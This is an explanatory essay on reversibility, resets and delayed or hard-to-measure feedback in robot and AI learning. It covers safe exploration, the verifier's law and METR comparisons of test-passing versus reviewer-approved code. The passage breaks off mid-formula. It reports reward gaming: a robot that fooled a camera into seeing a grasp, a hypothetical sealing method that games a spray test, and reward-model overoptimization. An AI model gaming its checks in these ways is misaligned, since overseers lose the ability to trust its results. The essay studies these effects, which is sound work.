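If a robot ruins a handmade mug, what it learns is useful only if it has other mugs to wash. The robots that learned to fold boxes by practice could improve because a person could hand them another piece of cardboard after each failure, but in many tasks the ruined object can't be replaced.

### Impossible to undo, or only expensive?

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the earlier state within $K$ steps. Real repairs also take money and labour, so it helps to add a budget $C$:

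$$\varphi_{K,C}(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\ \Pr\big(\text{back in } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps at a cost of at most } C \,\big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, and sup gives the highest chance of returning to $s$ under any policy. The value is 1 if some policy is certain to restore the state within the limits, and 0 if no policy can. No real state recurs exactly, so "back in $s$" has to mean back in a state that is just as good for the purpose.

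Suppose a crew pours a floor slab five centimetres too high, and $s$ is the empty mould. For the first hour or so, workers can shovel out the wet concrete, so $\varphi$ is close to 1 even when $K$ and $C$ are small. By the next day the concrete has hardened, and $\varphi$ is 0 under the same limits. If $K$ is two weeks and $C$ covers breaking out the slab and replacing the steel, $\varphi$ rises to nearly 1 again. Hardened concrete can't be turned back into a wet mix, but the crew only needs the empty mould, so the mistake is expensive to undo but not irreversible. After a fatal accident, $\varphi$ stays at 0 however large $K$ and $C$ become.

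Researchers who train robots usually call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get out of it without help. A cube on the floor, out of the robot's reach, meets this definition even though a person can pick it up in seconds. Most of their experiments are therefore about mistakes that can be undone, but only with a person's attention.

### Why trial and error needs resets

Resets let an agent try a different action in the same situation, and they get it out of situations where it can learn nothing more. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when resets become rare. Two publicly available vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, were trained further by trial and error on 16 simulated tasks like putting an object on a plate. Each task began where the previous one had ended, unless the simulator reset the scene in between.

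| Scene reset | OpenVLA's success rate | SpatialVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65% | 65% |
| After every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| After every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Between resets, the objects drifted apart and eventually left the arm's reach. Every attempt after that failed, so the model had no successes to learn from. The arm's starting position also mattered, because the models had learned from demonstrations that began in one fixed pose. Returning the arm to that pose before each task, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every 4 tasks and by 10 points with a reset every 32.

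Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, saw the same effect on a real robot arm. Their policy for putting a cube in a tray worked the first time when they ran it on its own. It failed all five times when each attempt began where the last had ended. Returning the arm to its usual pose solved the problem.

Resets matter even where nothing can break or get lost. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated agent trained without resets to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent earned the highest reward by keeping it there, so it stopped practicing the catch and never learned to catch the ball from below.

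### The trap argument

A trap is a state after which an agent can get no more reward. If the agent cannot recognize a trap before entering it, no exploration method can guarantee good results.

Suppose an excavator has to dig on one side of a marker. A gas main runs under either the left side or the right, the ground looks the same on both, and hitting the main ends the machine's work for good. Digging on the safe side earns 1 point per step for $T$ steps. An agent's regret is the reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If the excavator digs left with probability $p$, its expected regret is

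$$pT \ \text{ if the main is on the left,}\qquad (1-p)T \ \text{ if it is on the right.}$$

The two regrets add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more for any $p$. A better learning rule does not help, because the agent has to choose before it has any evidence. Refusing to dig gives a regret of $T$ in both cases, though it is still the sensible choice if hitting the main would do more harm than the trench is worth. If the damage could be undone, the agent could try the left side and, if that was a mistake, dig on the right from then on. Its regret would then not grow with $T$.

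For this reason, mathematical guarantees for exploring agents usually assume that the environment has no traps. The regret of the UCRL2 algorithm, for example, grows at most in proportion to $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to a logarithmic factor. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps, and $D$, the diameter, is the average time the best policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. If $D$ is finite, the regret per step shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. But no policy leads out of a trap, so in an environment that contains one, $D$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the regret.

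Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put the same point in terms of ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if an agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Most theory treats this as a harmless technical assumption, but a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require only that the agent can probably get back. An outbound policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

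$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

The agent starts at home, $s_0$, and somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The belief $\beta$ assigns a probability to each environment the agent might be in, and the agent has to use one return policy for all of them. In one example, the way home is through one of two exits, and the agent does not know which. Leaving home is unsafe even though a route back exists in either case, because the agent could not tell which route to take.

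Finding out whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists can take an impractical amount of computation, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested it in simulation on a real height map of two square kilometres of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up, so every crater was a possible trap. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, in the paper's units.

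| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than even the most cautious of the others. Among the rovers with a safety requirement, those allowed to take more risk explored more, although few space agencies would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover.

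This does not contradict the trap argument, because the rover began with satellite measurements and could see the slopes ahead, so it did not have to enter a crater to learn about it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) relies on a related assumption. Its algorithm starts from places known to be safe and works outward, using a statistical model in which nearby places tend to be similar. The model can be used to predict danger where a slope gets gradually steeper, but not where a pipe lies under level ground.

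An agent can also learn about a trap without falling into it if someone who knows where the trap is warns it, or if it can make the fatal mistake elsewhere, such as in a simulator.

### Learning to go back

Leave No Trace, the method that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed, makes the agent learn to undo a task while it learns to do it. It trains a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which earns reward for returning to a starting state. They work together as follows:

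1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The agent estimates $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the reward that the reset policy could still collect after that action. If resetting earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this is roughly the probability of getting back.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent cancels the action and the reset policy takes over early.
4. If nothing triggers an early reset, the reset policy takes over at the end of the attempt.
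5. If the reset policy fails $N$ times in a row, the agent asks a person to restore the scene.

Estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so in most of the experiments the agent trained 20 networks and cancelled an action if any of them gave a low estimate. Eysenbach and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, in which a person would reset the scene after every attempt. A simulated arm learning to push a puck that it could knock out of reach learned more slowly with their method, but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated two-legged runner learning to run near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

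The method still has to learn from some irreversible mistakes because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block that has slid out of reach. Checking one action at a time can let small risks build up. An action that leaves a 99% chance of return would pass any threshold below 0.99, but after 100 such actions, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance that the agent can still get back is $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$.

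### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from the order in which observations appear, without trying to reverse anything. The idea builds on earlier work such as *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), which gives the example of a broken vase. In recordings of a living room, the broken vase always appears after the whole one, but an open drawer appears both before and after a closed one. An order that never varies is a sign that something irreversible happened in between.

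To use this sign, the agent picks two observations from the same stretch of its experience, shuffles them, and trains a network to predict which came first. *Learning to Undo* (2025) explains how to read the result. If one state comes later almost every time, the change is essentially irreversible, and if it comes later about half the time, the change is probably reversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues also prove a link to their definition. Let $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that state $s$ comes after the state that action $a$ leads to, and let $\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ be the true probability that policy $\pi$ returns to $s$. Then

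$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi_\pi(s,a).$$

For example, an estimate of 0.05 means that the policy has at most a 10% chance of getting back, provided the estimate is accurate.

The agent can use these estimates in two ways. In reversibility-aware exploration, it receives a penalty for changes that look hard to reverse but may still make them if the reward is high enough. In reversibility-aware control, it rejects actions that seem too hard to reverse and keeps drawing new ones from its policy until one looks reversible enough.

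In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can get them stuck against a wall, an agent with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 test levels and did visibly better than the same agent without it. A second test involved crossing a garden where any grass the agent stepped on was ruined. An agent that rejected irreversible actions learned more slowly but never stepped on the grass during training. However, it had learned to estimate reversibility from recordings of another agent moving at random, and it could learn about grass from them only because that other agent had ruined some.

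Events can also occur in a fixed order out of habit. If a robot always opens the curtains before it makes the bed, opening the curtains will look irreversible in the recordings. Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent's behaviour being varied enough to prevent this. That is hard to achieve in dangerous settings, where the agent may have good reason to behave the same way every time.

### Asking for help

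Neither method can detect with certainty that an agent is stuck. Leave No Trace detects this by trying to reset and failing, which wastes time. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) proposed PAINT, which learns from human labels to recognize states where the agent is stuck. PAINT tries to avoid these states, but it calls for help only once it classifies the agent's current state as one of them.

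When a person comes to reset the scene, they also mark which recent states were irreversible. They only have to answer a few questions, because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. The person looks at the middle of the recording and says whether the robot could still have recovered. If it could, the search for the first irreversible state continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A recording of 100,000 states needs about 17 answers instead of 100,000. The labels train a network that estimates how likely a state is to be reversible, and the agent asks for help when the estimate falls below one half.

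The labels also change what the agent learns to do. Entering an irreversible state earns slightly less than the worst ordinary reward, $R_{\min}-\epsilon$, at every later step. The total value of being stuck is then

$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which is lower than the value of any state from which the agent can still recover. Without the penalty, a robot might learn that sweeping a mug off the table costs nothing.

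Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation. One robot had to put a mug in a given place without letting it leave a marked area, and another had to insert a peg without dropping it off the table. PAINT needed about 80 interventions for the mug and 124 for the peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. On the difficult handling tasks, PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods, including Leave No Trace and reversibility-aware exploration. Another method, which had no rule for requesting help, used only 10 interventions but made little progress.

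| Method | What signals danger | How the agent responds | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave No Trace | The reset policy looks unlikely to succeed | Cancels the action and goes back | Restore the scene after repeated failed resets |
| Reversibility-aware exploration | Events nearly always happen in one order | Takes a penalty for the change | Provide resets when the agent is stuck |
| PAINT | The state resembles ones that people marked as irreversible | Learns to avoid such states and calls for help in them | Restore the scene and label recent states |

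PAINT's low number of interventions does not include the work of labeling. The mug task took about 1,000 labels and the peg task about 2,000. For a simulated runner that could flip onto its back, PAINT needed around 750 resets and almost 9,000 labels. Asking for help after a mistake is also suitable only when the mistake can still be fixed, as with a mug dropped on the floor but not a ruptured gas main.

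### How much human work remains on real robots?

The experiments with all three methods ran in simulation, where resets take no human effort. Real robots can avoid many resets if engineers choose tasks that undo each other. According to Telrandhe and Sharma's review, a robot hand trained this way in 2021 for more than 60 hours without human resets.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, argue that a robot need not restore the scene between attempts. A robot that could tidy up after any failure would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn. In their system, FIND, a language model that can interpret images picks a task that is possible from the current scene, favouring those the robot has recently done badly. The model then judges success by comparing before-and-after photographs. The robot arm practised eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such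 as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down.

In a typical run, the arm made 456 attempts in six hours and needed a person 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The person stepped in 21 times because an object had landed in an awkward position, 7 times because objects had become hard to separate, and twice because an object had left the arm's reach. The success rate, averaged over five runs, rose from 55% to 71.9%. People had recorded 400 demonstrations beforehand, so the robot was refining skills it already partly had.

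Telrandhe and Sharma measured more closely how much human time such practice takes, using a cheap home-built arm. One policy put a cube in a tray and another took it out. Neither policy learned during the test, so the results don't show how much a robot would learn from this practice. Over 51 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded 58 times and people stepped in 11 times, including to set up the cube at the start. Telrandhe and Sharma report that these interventions took about five minutes of human time. But in both this experiment and FIND, someone had to stay close enough to respond, and neither paper includes that time.

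The experiment also tested a rule, similar to the one in Leave No Trace, that has the robot ask a person for help after two failures in a row. The rule saved no robot time. The robot put the cube in the tray on 8 of 13 attempts that followed a failure, about the same rate as its 28 of 47 overall, so help after a failure would have changed little. With so few attempts, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and help would benefit a robot more if it failed because an object was stuck.

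Telrandhe and Sharma propose giving each attempt a price instead. If attempt $n$ improves the robot's ability by $G_n$ and takes $t_n$ seconds, $d_n$ degrees of joint movement and $h_n$ human interventions, the robot should choose its attempts to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_{n}\big(G_n-\lambda_t t_n-\lambda_d d_n-\lambda_h h_n\big).$$

The weights $\lambda$ represent how much a second, a degree of movement and an interruption matter to the operator. If operators add a term for breakage, this weighting resolves the objection that Leave No Trace treats every reset as equally bad. Such a rule has been replayed on existing records but not yet run on the robot.

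Another approach is to automate the resets in advance. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote programs that reset the scene and checked the outcome, and people assessed and corrected these programs before training began. The agents then improved the robots' policies without further help. With eight robots, they reached a nearly perfect success rate at inserting pins into holes in about 40 minutes, where success meant inserting the pin within eight tries. A program can pull out a pin as often as necessary. Another task, cutting a plastic cable tie, can't be undone because each success uses up some of the tie, so it requires a supply of cheap replacements.

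Learned resets may be less useful for large pretrained models than Leave No Trace suggested. In the CRONOS simulations, training SpatialVLA to put objects back as well as do the tasks worked no better than resetting the scene every 32 tasks. Putting objects back was as hard to learn as the tasks themselves, and the model could still lose the objects while practising. Resetting the scene whenever an object had left the arm's reach worked much better, raising the success rate from 14% to 64%. It was also the best strategy when every method had the same total of 1,000 resets. The comparison did not include Leave No Trace's check on risky actions, but it suggests that a little well-timed human help can improve training more than learned resets can.

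Rare resets also had an advantage. Models trained with a reset every four tasks coped better with unfamiliar object positions and new task sequences than models trained with a tidy scene each time. So a messy scene is useful practice as long as the robot can still do something in it.

### Learning the irreversible part elsewhere

None of these methods lets an agent practise an irreversible mistake. Engineers can let it practise everything up to the mistake and obtain the missing knowledge another way, but each alternative has drawbacks.

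In simulation, the agent can make the mistake any number of times. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this by starting attempts from many different positions of the robot and the object, so the agent sees the difficult parts of a task from the beginning, without human demonstrations. The resulting policies worked on real robots without further training and tried again after failures, though the paper describes their success rates only as "non-trivial". However, the simulated physics may be wrong, and this matters most for disasters, because engineers have few recordings of them to check the simulator against. The training data for the walking simulator that Singh rebuilt, for example, contained no falls.

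A mock-up has real physics. An excavator could practise over an empty plastic pipe in a test pit, where a burst pipe would cost a few dollars. But someone has to rebuild the pit after each failure, so the agent gets far fewer attempts than in simulation. The real site may also have different soil or a pipe at an unexpected depth.

Demonstrations let an agent copy people who already know how to avoid irreversible mistakes. But, as usual with behaviour cloning, the agent gets little practice at recovering from its own errors.

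Cautious limits keep the agent away from danger. In ENPIRE, a robot that leaves its permitted range of movement fails the attempt immediately, and the system resets it. Such limits are easy to enforce but exclude some useful actions. An excavator that must stay a metre away from every mapped pipe will never learn to dig beside one, even though some jobs require it. The limit also doesn't stop the excavator from hitting pipes that are missing from the map.

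A person can be required to approve an irreversible action before the agent takes it. This slows the agent down, and it works only if the agent can tell which actions need approval. If a mistake would cost $L$, asking costs $c$, and the person would always catch the mistake, asking is worthwhile when the probability of the mistake is greater than $c/L$. If the mistake would cost \$20,000 and asking takes \$2 of a supervisor's time, that threshold is 1 in 10,000. An agent would need records of far more than 10,000 similar actions to estimate such a small risk, so it is simpler to require approval for a whole class of actions, such as any digging near a utility line.

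If the supervisor cannot see the pipe either, they are in the same position as the agent in the trap argument, and their approval is little more than another guess. The crew needs a safe way to find out where the pipe is. Crews already do this by digging a small hole by hand or with a vacuum hose until they can see the pipe. This is slow, but it lets them find the pipe without breaking it.

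## What can an agent learn when results are late or hard to measure?

When a crew uncovers a gas pipe by hand, they can see at once that it is intact. Other results of building work take longer to appear. A new roof may look perfect but start to leak five years later, and until then neither a person nor a robot can learn from the mistake.

Measurability has five parts. The table compares them for a software repair and a roof.

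| Part | Question | Software repair | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | When does the result arrive? | After ten seconds | After years |
| Noise | How often is the measurement wrong? | Rarely | An inspector may mistake condensation for a leak |
| Cost | What does a measurement take? | A little computing time | A visit by an inspector |
| Coverage | What does the check miss? | Faults that no test looks for | Water trapped in the insulation |
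| Attribution | Which action caused the result? | One of perhaps 50 edits | One of thousands of nails and seams, or a storm |

### Counting leaks

A computer that runs ten-second tests back to back produces about 3.15 million results a year, while a roof that may leak after five years produces none in the first year. Building many roofs at once gives more results, but they arrive just as late, and a company needs many roofs because leaks are rare.

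Suppose a robot seals roofs in two ways. With one method, a share $p_1=2\%$ of roofs leak within five years, and with the other $p_2=1\%$. The number of roofs needed per method to tell them apart is roughly

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 2{,}300.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the methods are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Only about 70 of the 4,600 roofs would leak. A company that builds 500 roofs a year would need more than nine years to build them all and another five to get the last results, while the computer would produce 4,600 test results in 13 hours.

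Inspection errors raise the number of roofs needed even further. If inspectors miss one leak in five and report leaks in 5% of sound roofs, they will report them in 6.5% of roofs sealed the first way and 5.75% of those sealed the second way. The company then needs about 16,000 roofs per method, seven times as many, and at least three-quarters of the reported leaks are false. Cost limits how many roofs anyone will inspect, since even the original 4,600 inspections would cost \$920,000 at \$200 a visit.

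A larger sample reduces the effect of noise but does not fix poor coverage. If inspectors check only ceilings, a sealing method that sends water into the walls will appear to work, and each additional roof they inspect will make the company more confident in the wrong method.

### Which action caused the result?

Researchers call the problem of attribution credit assignment. An agent has to work out how much each of its earlier actions contributed to a later result. The simplest policy-gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, hardly tries. It adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

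$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid b_t)\Big],$$

where $G$ is the total reward of the episode and each term in the sum points towards making one action more likely. Every action in a successful episode gets the same credit, including the bad ones. Over many episodes, good actions turn up more often in the successes, so the errors cancel out, but slowly.

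A robot laying a roof might make 100 independent choices, each between two options, and earn one point for each right choice. At first it guesses. If it gets a separate score for each choice, it only needs to try each option once. If it gets only the total, the other 99 choices typically move that total by about five points, which hides the one-point effect of any single choice. To meet the same statistical standard as before, the robot needs about 390 roofs with each option, or 780 in all, but it can use the same roofs to test all 100 choices. It can learn even less from a pass-or-fail result. If a roof passes only when ten particular choices are all right, a guessing robot passes on average once in 1,024 attempts and learns almost nothing from the failures.

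Delay makes it harder to tell which action caused a result, because more actions come between the two. Engineers often discount later rewards, partly to keep learning stable, but with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a reward that arrives 500 steps later has only 0.7% of its full weight.

A common remedy is a prediction network like the one Physical Intelligence trained for π\*0.6, which makes it possible to credit an action before the task ends. But the network must first learn from finished attempts, so it cannot learn from experience that a crooked seam leads to a leak until some roofs with crooked seams have leaked.

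### Why code and mathematics suit trial and error

Verifiable rewards avoid most of these difficulties because software tests and proof checkers are fast, inexpensive to run and consistent. In mathematics, a program can also compare a final answer with the known one.

One widely used training method, group relative policy optimization, shows how much it depends on such checks. A language model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The training program then calculates

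$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets $+1.73$ and each failure $-0.58$. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. The method needs many attempts from an identical starting point and a score for each one. No building site offers eight identical half-finished roofs. Even for code, every step of a passing attempt gets the same credit. Training works anyway because another eight attempts cost so little.

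*Rethinking verifiability* points out that problems can be checkable in different ways. A programming task may include its own tests, so an agent can check its work whenever it does the job. Only someone who has the answer can check a competition math problem, and training on such problems is useful only if the skill carries over to problems whose answers nobody knows yet. An agent can also create checks for parts of a problem as it works. For example, a roofing robot could test each seam by pulling on it before covering it.

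### Will AI master whatever is easy to check?

Wei generalizes from these cases with a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Checking a task can be much easier or harder than doing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check, whereas verifying every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

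*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking. The task must have an objectively right answer, each check must take only seconds, and it must be possible to run many checks at once. The result must also track real quality closely, and the score should be graded to rank imperfect answers. These conditions overlap heavily with the five parts of measurability. For example, a graded score helps with attribution because even failed attempts show which choices came closer. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

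Wei's law fits the rapid progress in programming and mathematics, but easy checking is not enough. Anyone can see whether a bed is made, yet Figure's best model failed to make one properly in a third of its attempts. Wei's conditions concern how results are checked, but a household robot also needs time for each attempt and someone to unmake the bed between attempts.

A check is not always necessary, either. Language models learned to write a decent letter largely by predicting existing text, and Helix 2.5 learned to fold towels from recordings. Neither needed a reward for the finished result. The law is therefore more convincing as a claim about learning by trial and error than about everything AI might learn.

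### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early that year, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to use, though four had passed every test. Those four still needed an average of 26 minutes of human work by METR's rough estimate, a third of the time the original programmers had taken for a typical task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed.

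METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a later, larger comparison, which produced the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing repairs. Four maintainers reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human repairs that their projects had accepted years before and approved only 68% of them, so human review is evidently noisy too. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, and the corrected rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Some rejected repairs were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the fault.

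*Are LLMs not getting better?* uses these data to question whether approval rates had risen at all. It cites the models' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. However, METR found only weak evidence that approval was improving more slowly than test scores, and the newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

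METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much stronger models and adds work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives some of the results. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did.

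Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that results like these show a delay rather than a permanent limit. He thinks people confuse being worse at a kind of work with improving slowly at it. He puts AI about two years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because the usual training methods still work on them but take longer, and because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. Research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest. METR's rising ratings for evaluation design support Todd's claim that AI is improving at such work. They are weaker evidence of how fast, since progress can't be measured reliably if the work can't be scored reliably. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

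OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks from the company's own employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's account of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the difficulty of checking results may explain only part of the gap.

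Another benchmark shows how much an agent's score depends on what is measured. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, which puts coding agents in a simulated company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change fixes the reported fault, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their 101 assignments. The test pass rate gives an agent more to learn from, but an employer would care more about the completion rate.

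Some faults appear only after a change has passed both tests and review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 changes by coding agents that open-source projects had accepted, along with 5,044 human changes to the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. For example, if 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent wrote 70% of the later fixes to its work, so the mistakes were often easy to repair. Still, a reward given at acceptance would have counted all of the agents' changes as successful.

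### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists have found that people also learn badly from poor feedback. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback leads people to the right conclusions and "wicked" if it misleads them. One of his examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the physician was carrying the infection from one mouth to the next. The physician got plenty of fairly quick feedback but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

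In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of experts such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to indicate what will happen, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can learn to recognise an infection in a premature baby before blood tests confirm it. People who pick shares get plenty of results, but the cues are too weak to support reliable intuition. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

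A roofing robot fails the second condition more clearly than the first. Water follows regular physical laws, so the cues exist, but the results come too late for the robot to connect the two. The robot can make this worse by requesting inspections only for seams it rates as doubtful, because it then never learns which of the seams it rated as sound were faulty.

In a later paper, Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer (2015) define a kind environment as one where the information people learn from matches the situation where they use it. By this definition, a simulator with instant, exact feedback is still wicked if its soil doesn't behave like real soil. The distinction therefore covers distribution shift as well as late or misleading results.

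The parallel between people and agents has limits. A thousand robots that pool their results could gather more experience in one season than a roofer does in a career, although the first leaks would still take years to appear. People need far fewer results because they can reason about causes. An apprentice who is told that water runs downhill can understand why the upper sheet must overlap the lower one without watching thousands of roofs fail. An AI model can pick up the same rule from text or demonstrations, so a wicked environment mainly limits what it can learn from its own practice.

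### Substitutes for the real result

Engineers can reward an agent for something they can measure sooner. Suppose a roofing company sprays each new roof with water the next day, and 20% of roofs sealed one way let in some damp, compared with 10% of those sealed the other way. About 200 roofs per method, rather than 2,300, are enough to detect this difference, and nobody has to wait five years. But the spray test is useful only if damp during the test predicts later leaks, and the company can establish that only from roofs with both a spray result and a five-year history.

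A learned reward model replaces a written scoring rule with human judgment. People compare pairs of attempts, and a network learns to give each attempt a score $r$ such that

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

If the model scores $A$ one point above the alternative, it predicts that people will prefer $A$ about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Such models reduce how much judging people have to do, but they cannot supply information that the judges lacked. If people compare photographs of two new roofs, the model learns which roof looks better.

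Language models can also act as judges. In its 2025 comparison, METR raised the question of how well they could score qualities such as readable code and good documentation. If they do this well, agents can train on those qualities too, which should narrow the gap between passing tests and passing review.

Vision models can inspect work quickly and cheaply, as one did in the FIND experiments. They suit objects whose state is visible, such as drawers and mugs, but not defects hidden behind a finished surface. An agent can also learn to exploit a single viewpoint. In the work by Christiano and colleagues, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A second camera would have shown that the robot was not holding the object.

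Added sensors can reveal problems that cameras miss. A moisture sensor under the roof covering records where and when water first got in, which improves coverage and attribution and shortens the delay before anyone notices. It also measures how much moisture is present, not just whether the roof leaked. If average moisture under two kinds of seam differs by half a standard deviation, about 63 roofs with each kind are enough to show it. But a seam that takes five years to crack will still take five years with a sensor under it. Engineers can age samples faster in a laboratory with heat and frost, but the result is another proxy for how the seam would last on a real roof.

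### When a better score means a worse result

A proxy that predicts the true result well can stop predicting it once an agent optimizes for the proxy. This could happen with the spray test if the robot discovers a third way of sealing a roof that passes the test but doesn't keep the roof watertight.

| Sealing method | Fails the spray test next day | Leaks within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overlap | 20% | 2% |
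| Wide overlap | 10% | 1% |
| Narrow overlap under thick sealant | 1% | 15% |

The better of the first two methods scores higher on the test. But if the robot can also choose the third, that method scores highest despite being the worst, because its sealant keeps water out until it cracks in the third winter. The company may have checked the test against years of records and found it reliable, since no human roofer had ever sealed a roof that way. Similarly, a policy that exploits a simulator's errors can score well in simulation without working well in reality.

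In one real case from medicine, a treatment improved the proxy but more patients died. Patients who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported a trial of two such drugs. The drugs had already been shown to suppress the irregular beats of the patients in the trial. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

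Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with language models. A large reward model played the part of the true human judgment, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers then generated many answers to each question and kept the one that a small model scored highest. If $d$ measures how far this selection moves the answers from the original model's usual ones, the true score followed

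$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

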